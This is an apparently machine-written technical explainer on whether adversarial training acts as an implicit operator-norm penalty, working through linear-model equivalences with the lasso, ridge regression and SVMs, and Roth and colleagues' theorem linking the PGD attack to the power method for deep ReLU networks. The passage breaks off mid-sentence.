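# Does adversarial training implicitly regularise the operator norms of a network's weights, and does that explain its robustness?

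## What are adversarial training and operator norms, and what exactly is being claimed?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier robust to small input changes chosen to cause errors. It shifts each training example, within a fixed limit, in the way that most increases the classifier's error, then fits the classifier to the shifted examples rather than the originals. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This is relevant to robustness because matrices make up most of a neural network, and a network that stretches a tiny input change into a large output change is easy to fool.

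One line of theory holds that adversarial training acts as an implicit penalty on an operator norm, and that this penalty explains the robustness. If the penalty were the full explanation, one could penalise the norm directly and skip the computationally intensive search for adversarial inputs. But the claim is ambiguous unless it specifies which matrix the norm belongs to, and some choices make it much stronger than others.

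### Perturbed inputs and the training objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for inputs that a network misclassifies after a hardly perceptible change. Given an image and a wrong label, they used optimisation to search for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that makes the network output that label. Most later work instead fixes the maximum size of the change in advance, called the perturbation budget ε, and searches within that budget for the change that most worsens the network's prediction.

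How much change a budget ε allows depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest of those absolute values. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, common for images, lets every colour value change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so changing each of them by the full ℓ∞ budget ε gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 55ε.

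Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum. With θ for the network's parameters, L for the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), and δ for the perturbation of an input x with label y, the objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

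The inner maximum is the problem of attacking a given network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice it is approximated. The approximation that needs the least compute takes a single step, moving every coordinate of the input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The projected gradient attack, or PGD, takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and projecting the result back into the allowed ball after every step. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value.

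### Why the choice of attack matters

Measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) defines robust accuracy by the worst case, as the probability of drawing an input whose entire ε-neighbourhood the classifier labels correctly. No practical attack searches the entire neighbourhood, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

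Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain why PGD with ten steps is a fairly weak attack. Its step size is fixed, and the outcome depends heavily on the value chosen. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, also depends on the scale of the network's logits (its raw class scores). Multiplying all the logits by a large constant changes no decisions, but it raises the network's confidence so close to 100% that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. The attack then stalls, and the network looks robust when it is not.

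Their remedy, AutoAttack, is an ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest point at which the decision changes, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein offered the ensemble as a minimal test for new defences, and it is still used that way. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark.

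Penalising a network's norms tends to change the scale of its logits. If a comparison between a norm penalty and adversarial training uses only ten-step PGD, the result may partly reflect how well the attack works at each network's logit scale.

Ten-step PGD is still useful for repeated checks because it takes little compute. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses it by default to compare robust accuracy on training and test data. This comparison can show robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in adversarial training while the robust training loss keeps improving.

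### Operator norms, with one matrix worked through

A matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse (in higher dimensions, the unit sphere into an ellipsoid). The half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the matrix's singular values, and the largest is its spectral norm. For example, if A has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then AᵀA has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5. The singular values of A are the square roots of these eigenvalues, about 6.71 and 2.24, so its spectral norm is about 6.71. A stretches the unit vector (1, 1)/√2 the most, sending it to (3, 9)/√2, which has that length.

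The spectral norm measures both input and output in ℓ2, so a different norm is relevant when an attack has an ℓ∞ budget. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses the general (p,q)-norm of a matrix A, which is the largest ℓq norm of Av over all inputs v whose ℓp norm is 1. This norm has a simple formula for several choices of p and q.

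| Input norm | Output norm | Rule | Value for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ1 | largest ℓ1 norm of a column | 7 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ2 | largest ℓ2 norm of a column | 5 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | largest absolute entry | 5 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | largest singular value | 6.71 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | largest ℓ2 norm of a row | 6.40 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | largest ℓ1 norm of a row | 9 |

The remaining combinations are NP-hard to compute, so no known method stays fast as the matrix grows. This matrix is small enough to check the corners of the square by hand. With an ℓ∞ input and an ℓ2 output, the corner (1, 1) gives the largest output, (3, 9), so the norm is 9.49.

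The dual norm of a vector w is the largest inner product it can have with a perturbation of unit size. Take w = (4, 5), the second row of A. Among perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of 1, (1, 1) gives the largest inner product, 4 + 5 = 9, which is the ℓ1 norm of w. With an ℓ2 norm of 1, the best perturbation points along w and gives 6.40, the ℓ2 norm of w. With an ℓ1 norm of 1, the best perturbation is (0, 1) and gives 5, the ℓ∞ norm of w. So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is dual to itself. In general, ℓp is dual to ℓp′, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. A row vector is also a matrix with one output, and its operator norm is this dual norm, so a penalty on a linear model's weight vector counts as an operator norm penalty.

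### From matrices to networks: the product bound

Near a given input x, a deep network behaves almost like a linear map. A small perturbation δ changes the output by roughly J(x)δ, where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input coordinate. The operator norm of J(x) therefore measures how sensitive the network is at x. A Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity over a region, as the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs in that region. The global Lipschitz constant covers all possible inputs, and a local one covers only the neighbourhood of given data points.

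Computing the global constant of a large network is intractable, but there is an easy upper bound. Szegedy and colleagues derived it for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers by zero and leave positive ones alone. A ReLU layer with weight matrix W and bias b maps x to max(0, Wx + b). Perturb its input by r. Before the ReLU, the output changes by Wr, whose length is at most ‖W‖·‖r‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. The ReLU cannot increase the distance between two vectors, so after it the change is still at most ‖W‖·‖r‖. That change is the perturbation that enters the next layer, where the same argument applies. After K layers

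‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖r‖.

This is the product bound. More generally, the Lipschitz constant of a composed function is at most the product of its parts' constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof.

Roth and colleagues write the same bound in terms of the Jacobian, and their form shows what it leaves out. Within a region where the same ReLUs are active, the Jacobian of the network is

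J(x) = W_K Φ_{K−1} W_{K−1} … Φ₁ W₁,

where each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Only the Φ matrices depend on the input. Since none has a spectral norm above 1, dropping them gives an upper bound that holds for every input but no longer carries any information about the data.

The bound also needs a known Lipschitz constant for every part of the network. The weight matrices' spectral norms alone don't bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activations by their spread over a batch of examples. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani and Daneshmand (2026) prove that such a network can have a Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially with depth even if no weight matrix has a spectral norm above 1.

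The idea of tying robustness to weight norms starts with this bound. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues proposed the layers' operator norms as a conservative measure of a network's instability and suggested penalising them. They noted that small bounds guarantee that no small perturbation can change the output much, but large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist. Yoshida and Miyato later added the squared spectral norms of all the weight matrices to the training loss. This is a global norm penalty because it does not depend on the data. A data-dependent norm penalty instead adds the operator norm of J(x) at the training points.

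### Three versions of the claim

The *linear version* concerns a model that scores an input by the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ and predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from its sign. Here the worst perturbation lowers the correct label's score by exactly ε times the dual norm of w. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, state the result for the logistic loss and an ℓ∞ budget, where the adversarial loss on one example becomes

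ln(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩ + ε‖w‖₁)).

This is exact for any size of ε. The norm appears inside the loss rather than as a separate term added to it, so its effect differs from example to example.

For deep networks, the *Jacobian version* of the claim is that adversarial training penalises the operator norm of J(x) at and near the training data. Roth and colleagues prove an equivalence of this kind for small enough budgets and a particular choice of loss. The *weight version* is the stronger claim that adversarial training also shrinks the norms of the weight matrices.

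The Jacobian version of the claim does not imply the weight version. The product bound shows that small weight norms force a small Jacobian, but a small Jacobian is compatible with weight norms of any size. For example, a two-layer network with a ReLU between its layers could have a first matrix that multiplies the two coordinates by 100 and 0.01, and a second that multiplies them by 0.01 and 100. Both spectral norms are 100, so the product bound is 10,000. Yet the factors cancel, and the network never stretches anything by a factor of more than 1. Replacing both matrices with the identity lowers the product bound to 1 without changing the function the network computes.

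The adversarial loss depends only on the function that a network computes, so it is identical for these two networks at every budget. In the linear model, the function determines the weight vector uniquely, so two models that compute the same function cannot have different weight norms. If adversarially trained deep networks do have smaller weight norms, the cause must lie at least partly outside the adversarial objective, in an added penalty, the starting weights, or the training algorithm.

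### Implicit penalty and implicit bias

The phrase "implicit regularisation" covers two mechanisms. An implicit penalty is part of the objective without being added as a separate term, like the ε‖w‖₁ in the logistic loss above, so it affects any algorithm that minimises that objective. Implicit bias comes from the optimiser, the algorithm (usually some form of gradient descent) that adjusts the weights step by step. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, describe it as a tendency of optimisation methods to give solutions properties that the loss function does not explicitly encode. It matters when many solutions fit the data equally well, because it then helps determine which one the optimiser reaches.

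Even a linear model can show both. In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) studied data that a linear classifier can separate without error. They found a threshold in the perturbation budget, equal to the largest distance that a separating boundary can keep from all the training points, measured in the perturbation's norm. Above this threshold, adversarial training has a single finite solution, which ordinary training with an explicit dual-norm penalty would also reach. Below it, the adversarial loss can approach zero only as the weights grow without limit, so there is no finite minimiser and the optimiser determines the direction in which the weights grow.

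That direction maximises the robust margin, the smallest margin over all allowed perturbations of the training points, for weights of fixed size. "Size" here means the norm that belongs to the optimiser, which for gradient descent is ℓ2. Tsilivis and colleagues restate the result in a form that separates the two influences. Among the weight vectors that classify every unperturbed training point with a margin of at least 1, training heads in the direction of the one that minimises

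(optimiser's norm of w) + λ · (dual norm of w),

where λ grows with the budget. With gradient descent and an ℓ∞ budget, the first term is the ℓ2 norm and the second is the ℓ1 norm. Switching to a different optimiser replaces the first term and leaves the second in place.

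## When is adversarial training exactly a norm penalty?

In a linear model, adversarial training puts the dual norm of the weights inside the loss on each example. The norm becomes a separate penalty, like those in ridge regression and support vector machines, only for some loss functions and some ways of dividing the attacker's budget among the training examples.

### The logistic loss, with numbers

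A linear classifier's margin on an example is m = y(⟨w, x⟩ + b), where b is a constant offset. The margin is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes it by y⟨w, δ⟩, which an attacker with budget ε can make as low as −ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm. The logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−m)), falls as the margin grows, so for any attack norm the adversarial loss is

ln(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖\*))).

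Suppose w = (2, −1) and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, and w has ℓ1 norm 3. On an example with label +1, the worst perturbation subtracts 0.1 from the first coordinate and adds 0.1 to the second. This lowers the margin by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, whether the margin starts at 1.5 or 10.

| Margin | Margin after attack | Loss | Loss after attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
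| −5 | −5.3 | 5.007 | 5.305 | 0.298 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.201 | 0.263 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 0.000045 | 0.000061 | 0.000016 |

An ℓ1 penalty of 0.1‖w‖₁ would add 0.3 to the loss in every row. Adversarial training adds almost as much on the badly misclassified example, about a fifth as much at a margin of 1.5, and almost nothing at a margin of 10. For a small budget, the increase in loss is roughly ε‖w‖\* times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so it shrinks as the model becomes confident and correct.

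The same reasoning covers many other losses. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any convex loss satisfying a mild continuity condition, the worst perturbation shifts the score by either +ε‖w‖\* or −ε‖w‖\*, so checking those two values is enough to find the worst-case loss.

### Squared loss

In regression the target y is a number and the residual is r = y − ⟨w, x⟩. The attacker can shift the prediction by up to ε‖w‖\* in either direction, and the worst choice pushes it further from the target. The squared loss becomes

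(|r| + ε‖w‖\*)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*².

The last term is an ordinary penalty on the squared norm, and it remains even when the model fits the example perfectly. The middle term grows with the residual. With the weights and budget from the example above, the attack adds 0.09 to the loss at a residual of 0, 0.69 at a residual of 1 and 3.09 at a residual of 5. Unlike the logistic penalty, this penalty never vanishes, but both are largest on the examples the model fits worst.

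### Several outputs

If the model has several outputs and a weight matrix W, an attack can change the output by up to ε times the operator norm of W. How much that change increases the loss depends on its direction.

For the matrix A from the previous section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and a spectral norm of 6.71, an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.1 can move the output by up to 0.671. In this example, the error is the Euclidean length of the residual and starts at 1. If the residual points along (1, 3), the output direction in which A stretches most, the best attack raises the error to 1.671. If it points along (3, −1), the best attack raises the error to only 1.25. So ε times the operator norm is an upper limit on the added error, and the best attack reaches it when the residual is zero or lines up with the direction of greatest stretch.

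A classifier's loss depends on the differences between its class scores. If the rows of A are the weights for two classes, an attack can reduce the lead of one class over the other by at most ε times the dual norm of the difference between the rows. For an ℓ2 budget this is 5.10ε, while the bound from the spectral norm alone is √2 × 6.71ε, or 9.49ε. So even for a linear classifier, the operator norm of the whole weight matrix bounds the effect of an attack but does not determine it.

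### How the attacker's budget is shared

For one output and the absolute error |r|, the adversarial loss is |r| + ε‖w‖\*, which is exactly an added norm penalty. The hinge loss for margin m, max(0, 1 − m), becomes max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖\*) under attack, which is close to an added norm penalty. With the same weights and budget as before, the attack raises the loss by the full 0.3 for an example with a margin of 0.5, but an example with a margin of 1.5 has zero loss with or without the attack.

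A support vector machine minimises the hinge loss plus a norm penalty. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that this is exactly a robust training problem in which the attacker divides a single budget c among all the training examples. Suppose that no linear classifier classifies every example correctly. Whatever the weights, the attacker can use all of c on one misclassified example, which raises the total loss by c‖w‖\*. Splitting the budget cannot raise the loss by more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖\*.

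On separable data, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the adversarial loss, because a correctly classified example can be perturbed somewhat without increasing its loss. Xu and colleagues note that data are always separable with some popular kernels, which are functions that let a linear method work on nonlinear features of the input.

Adversarial training normally limits the perturbation of each example separately. Xu and colleagues considered this too pessimistic because, if each of n examples can move by up to c, the total perturbation can reach nc, and so can the coefficient of the resulting penalty.

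Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out the corresponding conditions for regression. They collected the residuals of all n examples into one vector and measured its size with an ℓp norm. When each example has its own budget, the worst case equals an added norm penalty only for p = 1 (the sum of the absolute errors) and p = ∞ (the largest absolute error). Least squares, with p = 2, fails the test. For an ℓ∞ budget, their bounds place the worst-case error between

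‖r‖₂ + ε‖w‖₁ and ‖r‖₂ + √n·ε‖w‖₁.

With 10,000 examples, the penalties in these two bounds differ by a factor of 100. The upper bound is exact when all the residuals have the same size. Bertsimas and Copenhaver constructed cases in which the robust and penalised problems have no solution in common at any penalty strength.

They did find an exact match for least squares when the limit applies to an operator norm of the perturbation matrix, which stacks the changes to all the examples. The operator norm here measures the attacker's changes to the data, and the penalty on the model is an ordinary vector norm. For example, limiting how far each feature can change across the whole dataset produces the square-root lasso, which minimises the root mean squared error plus an ℓ1 penalty.

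Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, place the square-root lasso and adversarial training at two ends of one family. Each example i has its own budget tᵢ, and the family differs in how freely the attacker can move budget between examples. At one end every example gets the same ε, which is adversarial training. At the other end only the average of tᵢ² has a limit, ε². The attacker then does best by making each budget proportional to the example's residual, and the objective becomes

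(root-mean-square residual + ε‖w‖\*)².

Minimising this is the same as minimising the expression inside the brackets, which includes the norm as an added penalty. Pooling the budget makes the equivalence exact for least squares, as it does for support vector machines.

### Ridge, lasso and minimum-norm solutions

Ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂² to the mean squared error, and the lasso adds λ‖w‖₁, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Averaged over the training set, the adversarial objective is

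mean of r² + 2ε‖w‖\* · (mean of |r|) + ε²‖w‖\*².

If the mean absolute residual were constant, this would be a fixed penalty on the norm. Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which the mean absolute residual is constant at the solution: the targets are positive, the features average to zero, and the dual norm of the weights is small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Every residual is then positive, so the mean absolute residual equals the mean target minus the mean prediction. The mean prediction is zero because the features are centred, which leaves only the mean target, a constant. Under these conditions, the solution for an ℓ∞ budget is also a lasso solution for some λ, and a similar argument links an ℓ2 budget to ridge regression.

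The conditions are restrictive, since they describe a model that underpredicts every training example. But Ribeiro and colleagues show that the solutions are still approximately the same when the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. They plotted the weights against the budget or penalty strength for a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, and the curves for ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso were almost indistinguishable.

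Ridge regression and ℓ2 adversarial training also gave similar curves, except at large budgets. Ridge weights shrink gradually without reaching zero, but *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) found that the adversarially trained weights all dropped to zero at a budget of about 0.3. The 2023 paper proves that zero weights are optimal if and only if ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where the rows of X are the inputs, y is the vector of targets, and the norm in the numerator is the one used to measure the size of the attack.

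Adversarial training also has a threshold at small ε. When a model has more weights than training examples, many weight vectors usually interpolate the data, meaning they fit every example exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the interpolating solution with the smallest dual norm minimises the adversarial loss if and only if ε is below a positive threshold, which they compute from the data. By contrast, ridge regression and the lasso approach their minimum-norm solutions only as the penalty shrinks to zero.

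A single training example shows how adversarial training differs from ridge regression. Let x have length 1 and let its target be 1. The best weight vector is a multiple a of x, and the adversarial objective is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². Raising a from 0 to 1 shrinks the residual at rate 1 and increases the norm term at rate ε, so the best choice is a = 1, a perfect fit, if ε is below 1, and a = 0 if ε is above 1. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly with λ. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error fell abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold.

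The norm of the weights also limits the damage from an attack at test time. For a linear model, an attack raises the root-mean-square error by at most ε‖w‖\*, so the interpolating solution with the smallest ‖w‖\* has the lowest bound. Minimising a norm gives this guarantee only if the norm matches the attack. A solution that minimises the ℓ2 norm can have an ℓ1 norm up to √d times its ℓ2 norm, where d is the number of features, which leaves it vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks in high dimensions.

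### A penalty that adapts to the error

To guarantee a small prediction error, the lasso needs a λ proportional to the noise level in the targets, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial training with a budget ε that does not depend on the noise level. If the noise doubles, the residuals roughly double, and the effective penalty in the middle term, 2ε × (mean of |r|), rises with them. The square-root lasso was already known to have this property, and Stefansson and colleagues extend it, along with both thresholds, to the whole family between the two methods.

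Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, follows the penalty during training. The setting is least squares on Gaussian data with an ℓ2 budget, trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one new example at a time. As the dimension grows, training behaves like ridge regression with a changing learning rate and a changing penalty. If s is the model's current root-mean-square error on unperturbed data, the effective ridge penalty is

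(ε² + ε√(2/π) · s/‖w‖₂) / (1 + ε√(2/π) · ‖w‖₂/s).

With a budget of 0.1 and ‖w‖₂ = 1, this penalty is about 0.083 when s is 1 and 0.010 when s is 0.1. If the ratio of ‖w‖₂ to s converges, the weights converge to the ridge solution for the final value of the penalty. So no single λ reproduces the path the weights take during adversarial training, even when they end at a ridge solution.

The derivations only require the model to be linear in whatever the attacker perturbs. A kernel method is linear in its features, and *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) uses this to extend the linear results to nonparametric models. Xu and colleagues had already shown that, under weak conditions, robustness to perturbed features implies robustness to perturbed inputs.

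### Translation or scaling?

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argue that adversarial training works differently from weight decay, an added penalty on the size of the weights. Let d be an example's distance from the decision boundary, counted as positive on the correct side. The margin is then ‖w‖₂d, and the logistic loss under an ℓ2 attack is

ln(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂(d − ε))).

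In this form, adversarial training moves every example towards the boundary by ε, and possibly across it. Weight decay does not change the distances to the boundary, but it changes ‖w‖₂, which scales the loss.

Multiplying out the bracket gives m − ε‖w‖₂, so the translation is the same as the norm term derived earlier. Adversarial training and weight decay differ in how they treat the length of w. Lengthening w without changing its direction lowers the adversarial loss on examples more than ε from the boundary and raises it on examples that are closer or misclassified, whereas weight decay penalises length in both cases. In the separable case described earlier, where some boundary keeps every training example more than ε away, the adversarial loss puts no limit on the length. On this point, Galloway and colleagues are right that the methods are not interchangeable.

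*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives a combined regulariser of the form ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂ for a linear classifier trained adversarially with an ℓ∞ budget and weight decay. This is similar to the elastic net, which mixes the lasso and ridge penalties.

Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that the adversarial penalty could disappear once a model became confident. Galloway and colleagues respond that this happens only for predictions that are both confident and correct, and that a large budget keeps many examples in the region where the loss is nearly a straight line. This is consistent with the worked example, where the penalty had almost its full strength at a margin of −5.

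They also claim that a large budget could teach a model to prefer wrong predictions, but the derivation does not support this. For weights of a given norm, lowering any margin always raises the adversarial loss. Setting the weights and bias to zero gives an average loss of ln 2. Because the loss is convex, any solution at least that good must have an average margin of at least ε‖w‖\*. When the budget is too large, the model minimises the loss by ignoring the input. Galloway and colleagues found that training failed when they raised ε to 0.5 on images with pixel values between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation of that size can remove everything the model could learn from by turning every image the same uniform grey.

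The main experiment used logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. The attack moved every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that raises the loss. This is the exact worst case for a linear model, so a weak attack cannot explain the differences. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported the result for ordinary training.

| Training | Error on clean images | Error under attack |
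|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 99% |
| ℓ2 penalty, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| ℓ2 penalty, λ = 0.05, starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 | 4% | 59% |
| ℓ1 penalty, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

At about the same clean error, adversarial training gave the most robust network, followed by the ℓ1 penalty and then the two ℓ2 penalties. The ℓ1 penalty is expected to work better than ℓ2 against an ℓ∞ attack because ℓ1 is the dual norm of ℓ∞. An ℓ1 penalty with λ = 32, which Galloway and colleagues call exceedingly high, reduced the error under attack to 25%.

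They did not regard these low error rates as proof of robustness. Setting a few pixels to 1, at the positions of the largest positive and negative weights, reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance. They reported the same weakness in a model trained with a strong ℓ1 penalty, while the model with the ℓ2 penalty and the informed starting point was reasonably robust to both attacks. The dual norm helps explain this. The effect of changing a few pixels by a large amount depends on the largest individual weights, and a model can have a small ℓ1 norm even when nearly all its weight is on a few pixels.

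## What has been proved about deep networks?

For deep ReLU networks, Roth and colleagues proved that one form of adversarial training is equivalent to penalising an operator norm of the Jacobian at the training points. The theorem covers small perturbation budgets and an attack designed to change the network's logits as much as possible. In standard adversarial training, the attack is designed to increase the cross-entropy loss instead. To first order, this training penalises a different quantity, which can fall while the operator norm rises.

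### A network inside one linear region

The inputs that share a set of active ReLUs form a linear region, within which f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x)δ holds exactly.

Whether an attack can leave the region depends on how close each unit is to switching. Let a be a unit's value just before the ReLU and b the gradient of a with respect to the input. As with the margin of a linear model, an attack with budget ε can change a by at most ε‖b‖\*, so the unit cannot switch if |a| > ε‖b‖\*. If this holds for every unit in the network, the whole ball of allowed perturbations lies in one region. This is a strict condition for a network with many thousands of units.

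Inside the region, the definition of the operator norm immediately gives

max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q = ε‖J(x)‖_(p,q).

A penalty on the largest change in the logits is therefore a penalty on the (p,q)-norm of the Jacobian, for any p and q. In practice, training only approximates this largest change, using the projected gradient attack. In the harder part of the theorem, Roth and colleagues show that this attack takes the same steps as a classical method for estimating operator norms.

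### The power method and the attack

The power method finds the direction that a matrix stretches most. For a Jacobian J, each round multiplies the current direction v by J and normalises the result to get an output direction u. It then multiplies u by Jᵀ and normalises again to get the next v. In a network, the multiplications by J and Jᵀ are a forward and a backward pass.

This example uses the matrix A from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), as the Jacobian and starts from v = (1, 0). The forward pass gives (3, 4), which normalises to u = (0.6, 0.8). The backward pass gives Aᵀu = (5, 4), which normalises to v = (0.781, 0.625). In the second round, the forward pass gives (2.343, 6.247), which normalises to (0.351, 0.936), and the backward pass gives (4.799, 4.682), which normalises to (0.716, 0.698). The iteration converges to (0.707, 0.707), which A stretches by a factor of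 6.708. Each round shrinks v's component along the second singular vector ninefold relative to its component along the first, because the squared singular values are 45 and 5.

An attack on a network with this Jacobian maximises the ℓ2 distance between the clean and perturbed logits, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. The distance is zero at the clean input and has no gradient there, so the attack must start elsewhere, for example at δ = (0.1, 0). The forward pass gives a logit change of (0.3, 0.4). The gradient of the distance with respect to the perturbed logits is that change normalised, (0.6, 0.8), and backpropagating it to the input gives (5, 4). The attack steps in this direction and projects back into the ball. If the step is very large, the starting perturbation has a negligible effect, and the projected perturbation is approximately 0.1 × (0.781, 0.625).

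| Round | Power method direction | Stretch | Attack perturbation | Logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 5 | (0.1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.781, 0.625) | 6.672 | (0.0781, 0.0625) | 0.6672 |
| 2 | (0.716, 0.698) | 6.708 | (0.0716, 0.0698) | 0.6708 |

The theorem states that the two procedures coincide in this way under four conditions:

- The ball of allowed perturbations lies inside one linear region.
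- The attack's step size tends to infinity.
- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the clean and perturbed logits.
- p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞.

The proof substitutes these conditions into the attack's update rule. The single region makes the Jacobian the same at every point the attack visits, so the logit change is exactly εJ(x)v. The infinite step size removes the previous perturbation from the update, which leaves the power method's update multiplied by ε.

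A finite step turns the perturbation more slowly. In the example, a step of 0.02 turns it by about 6 degrees in the first round, while the infinite step turns it by 39 degrees. After ten rounds with the smaller step, the logit change is 0.663, slightly less than the infinite step produces in one round. Roth and colleagues' experiments used ten steps of this relative size and a cross-entropy attack, so they don't meet the theorem's conditions.

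The restriction on p comes from the projection. The attack uses a formula to turn the gradient into the steepest step for the ℓp norm, and projecting a very large step applies the same formula again. For p = 1, 2 or ∞, the second application changes nothing. For p = 4, the formula takes the cube root of each coordinate before rescaling, so applying it twice takes the ninth root and gives a different direction.

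The equivalence also limits how much computation a direct penalty could save. Each round of the power method needs a forward and a backward pass for every training example, and Roth and colleagues note that their penalty takes as much computation as adversarial training.

### When the norm is NP-hard to compute

The theorem covers norms that are NP-hard to compute, including the one for an ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ2 distance between logits. Objois and Vladu (2025) point out in *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* that computing an operator norm means maximising a convex function over a convex set, a problem that the usual tools of convex optimisation do not solve. With an ℓ∞ budget, the maximum lies at a corner of a cube, which has more than 10⁹²⁴ corners for an image with 3,072 colour values.

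These norms are hard to compute in general because they can encode a problem known to be hard. A large number of candidates would not be enough to make them hard. Any graph can be written as a matrix with one column per node and one row per edge, where each row has 1 and −1 at the edge's two ends and 0 elsewhere. A corner of the cube assigns +1 or −1 to every node, which splits the nodes into two groups. An edge between the groups produces an output of size 2, and an edge within a group produces 0. The squared norm is therefore four times the largest number of edges that any split can cut. For a triangle that number is 2, so the norm is √8. Finding that number for graphs in general is the NP-hard problem MAXCUT. Objois and Vladu describe a similar link for the norm with ℓ∞ input and ℓ1 output, which is NP-hard even to approximate beyond a certain precision.

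An iterative method can therefore stop at the wrong corner. With an ℓ∞ input and an ℓ2 output, A has norm 9.49, which it reaches at (1, 1). If the power method starts at (1, −1) instead, the forward pass gives (3, −1) and the backward pass gives a multiple of (5, −5). For an ℓ∞ budget, the next direction consists of the signs of that vector, which are again (1, −1), so the method stays at this corner and returns a norm of 3.16. From a uniformly random start in the square, it returns this wrong value one time in ten.

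Under the theorem's conditions, the attack gets stuck from exactly the same starting points as the norm estimate. The two match at every round, but neither is guaranteed to find the operator norm, so a small value at the end of training could reflect a small norm or a failed search.

*Computing the norm of nonnegative matrices and the log-Sobolev constant* (Gautier, Hein and Tudisco, 2020) reviews the cases in which the power method is guaranteed to succeed. These involve matrices without negative entries and starting points with positive coordinates. A is such a matrix, and every positive start reaches (1, 1). A trained network's Jacobian normally has entries of both signs, and no general guarantee exists for such matrices. But when p = q = 2, the power method finds the largest singular value from almost every start, so the theorem is most informative about ℓ2 attacks.

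### How close is this to standard adversarial training?

Written out in full, the training objective in the theorem is

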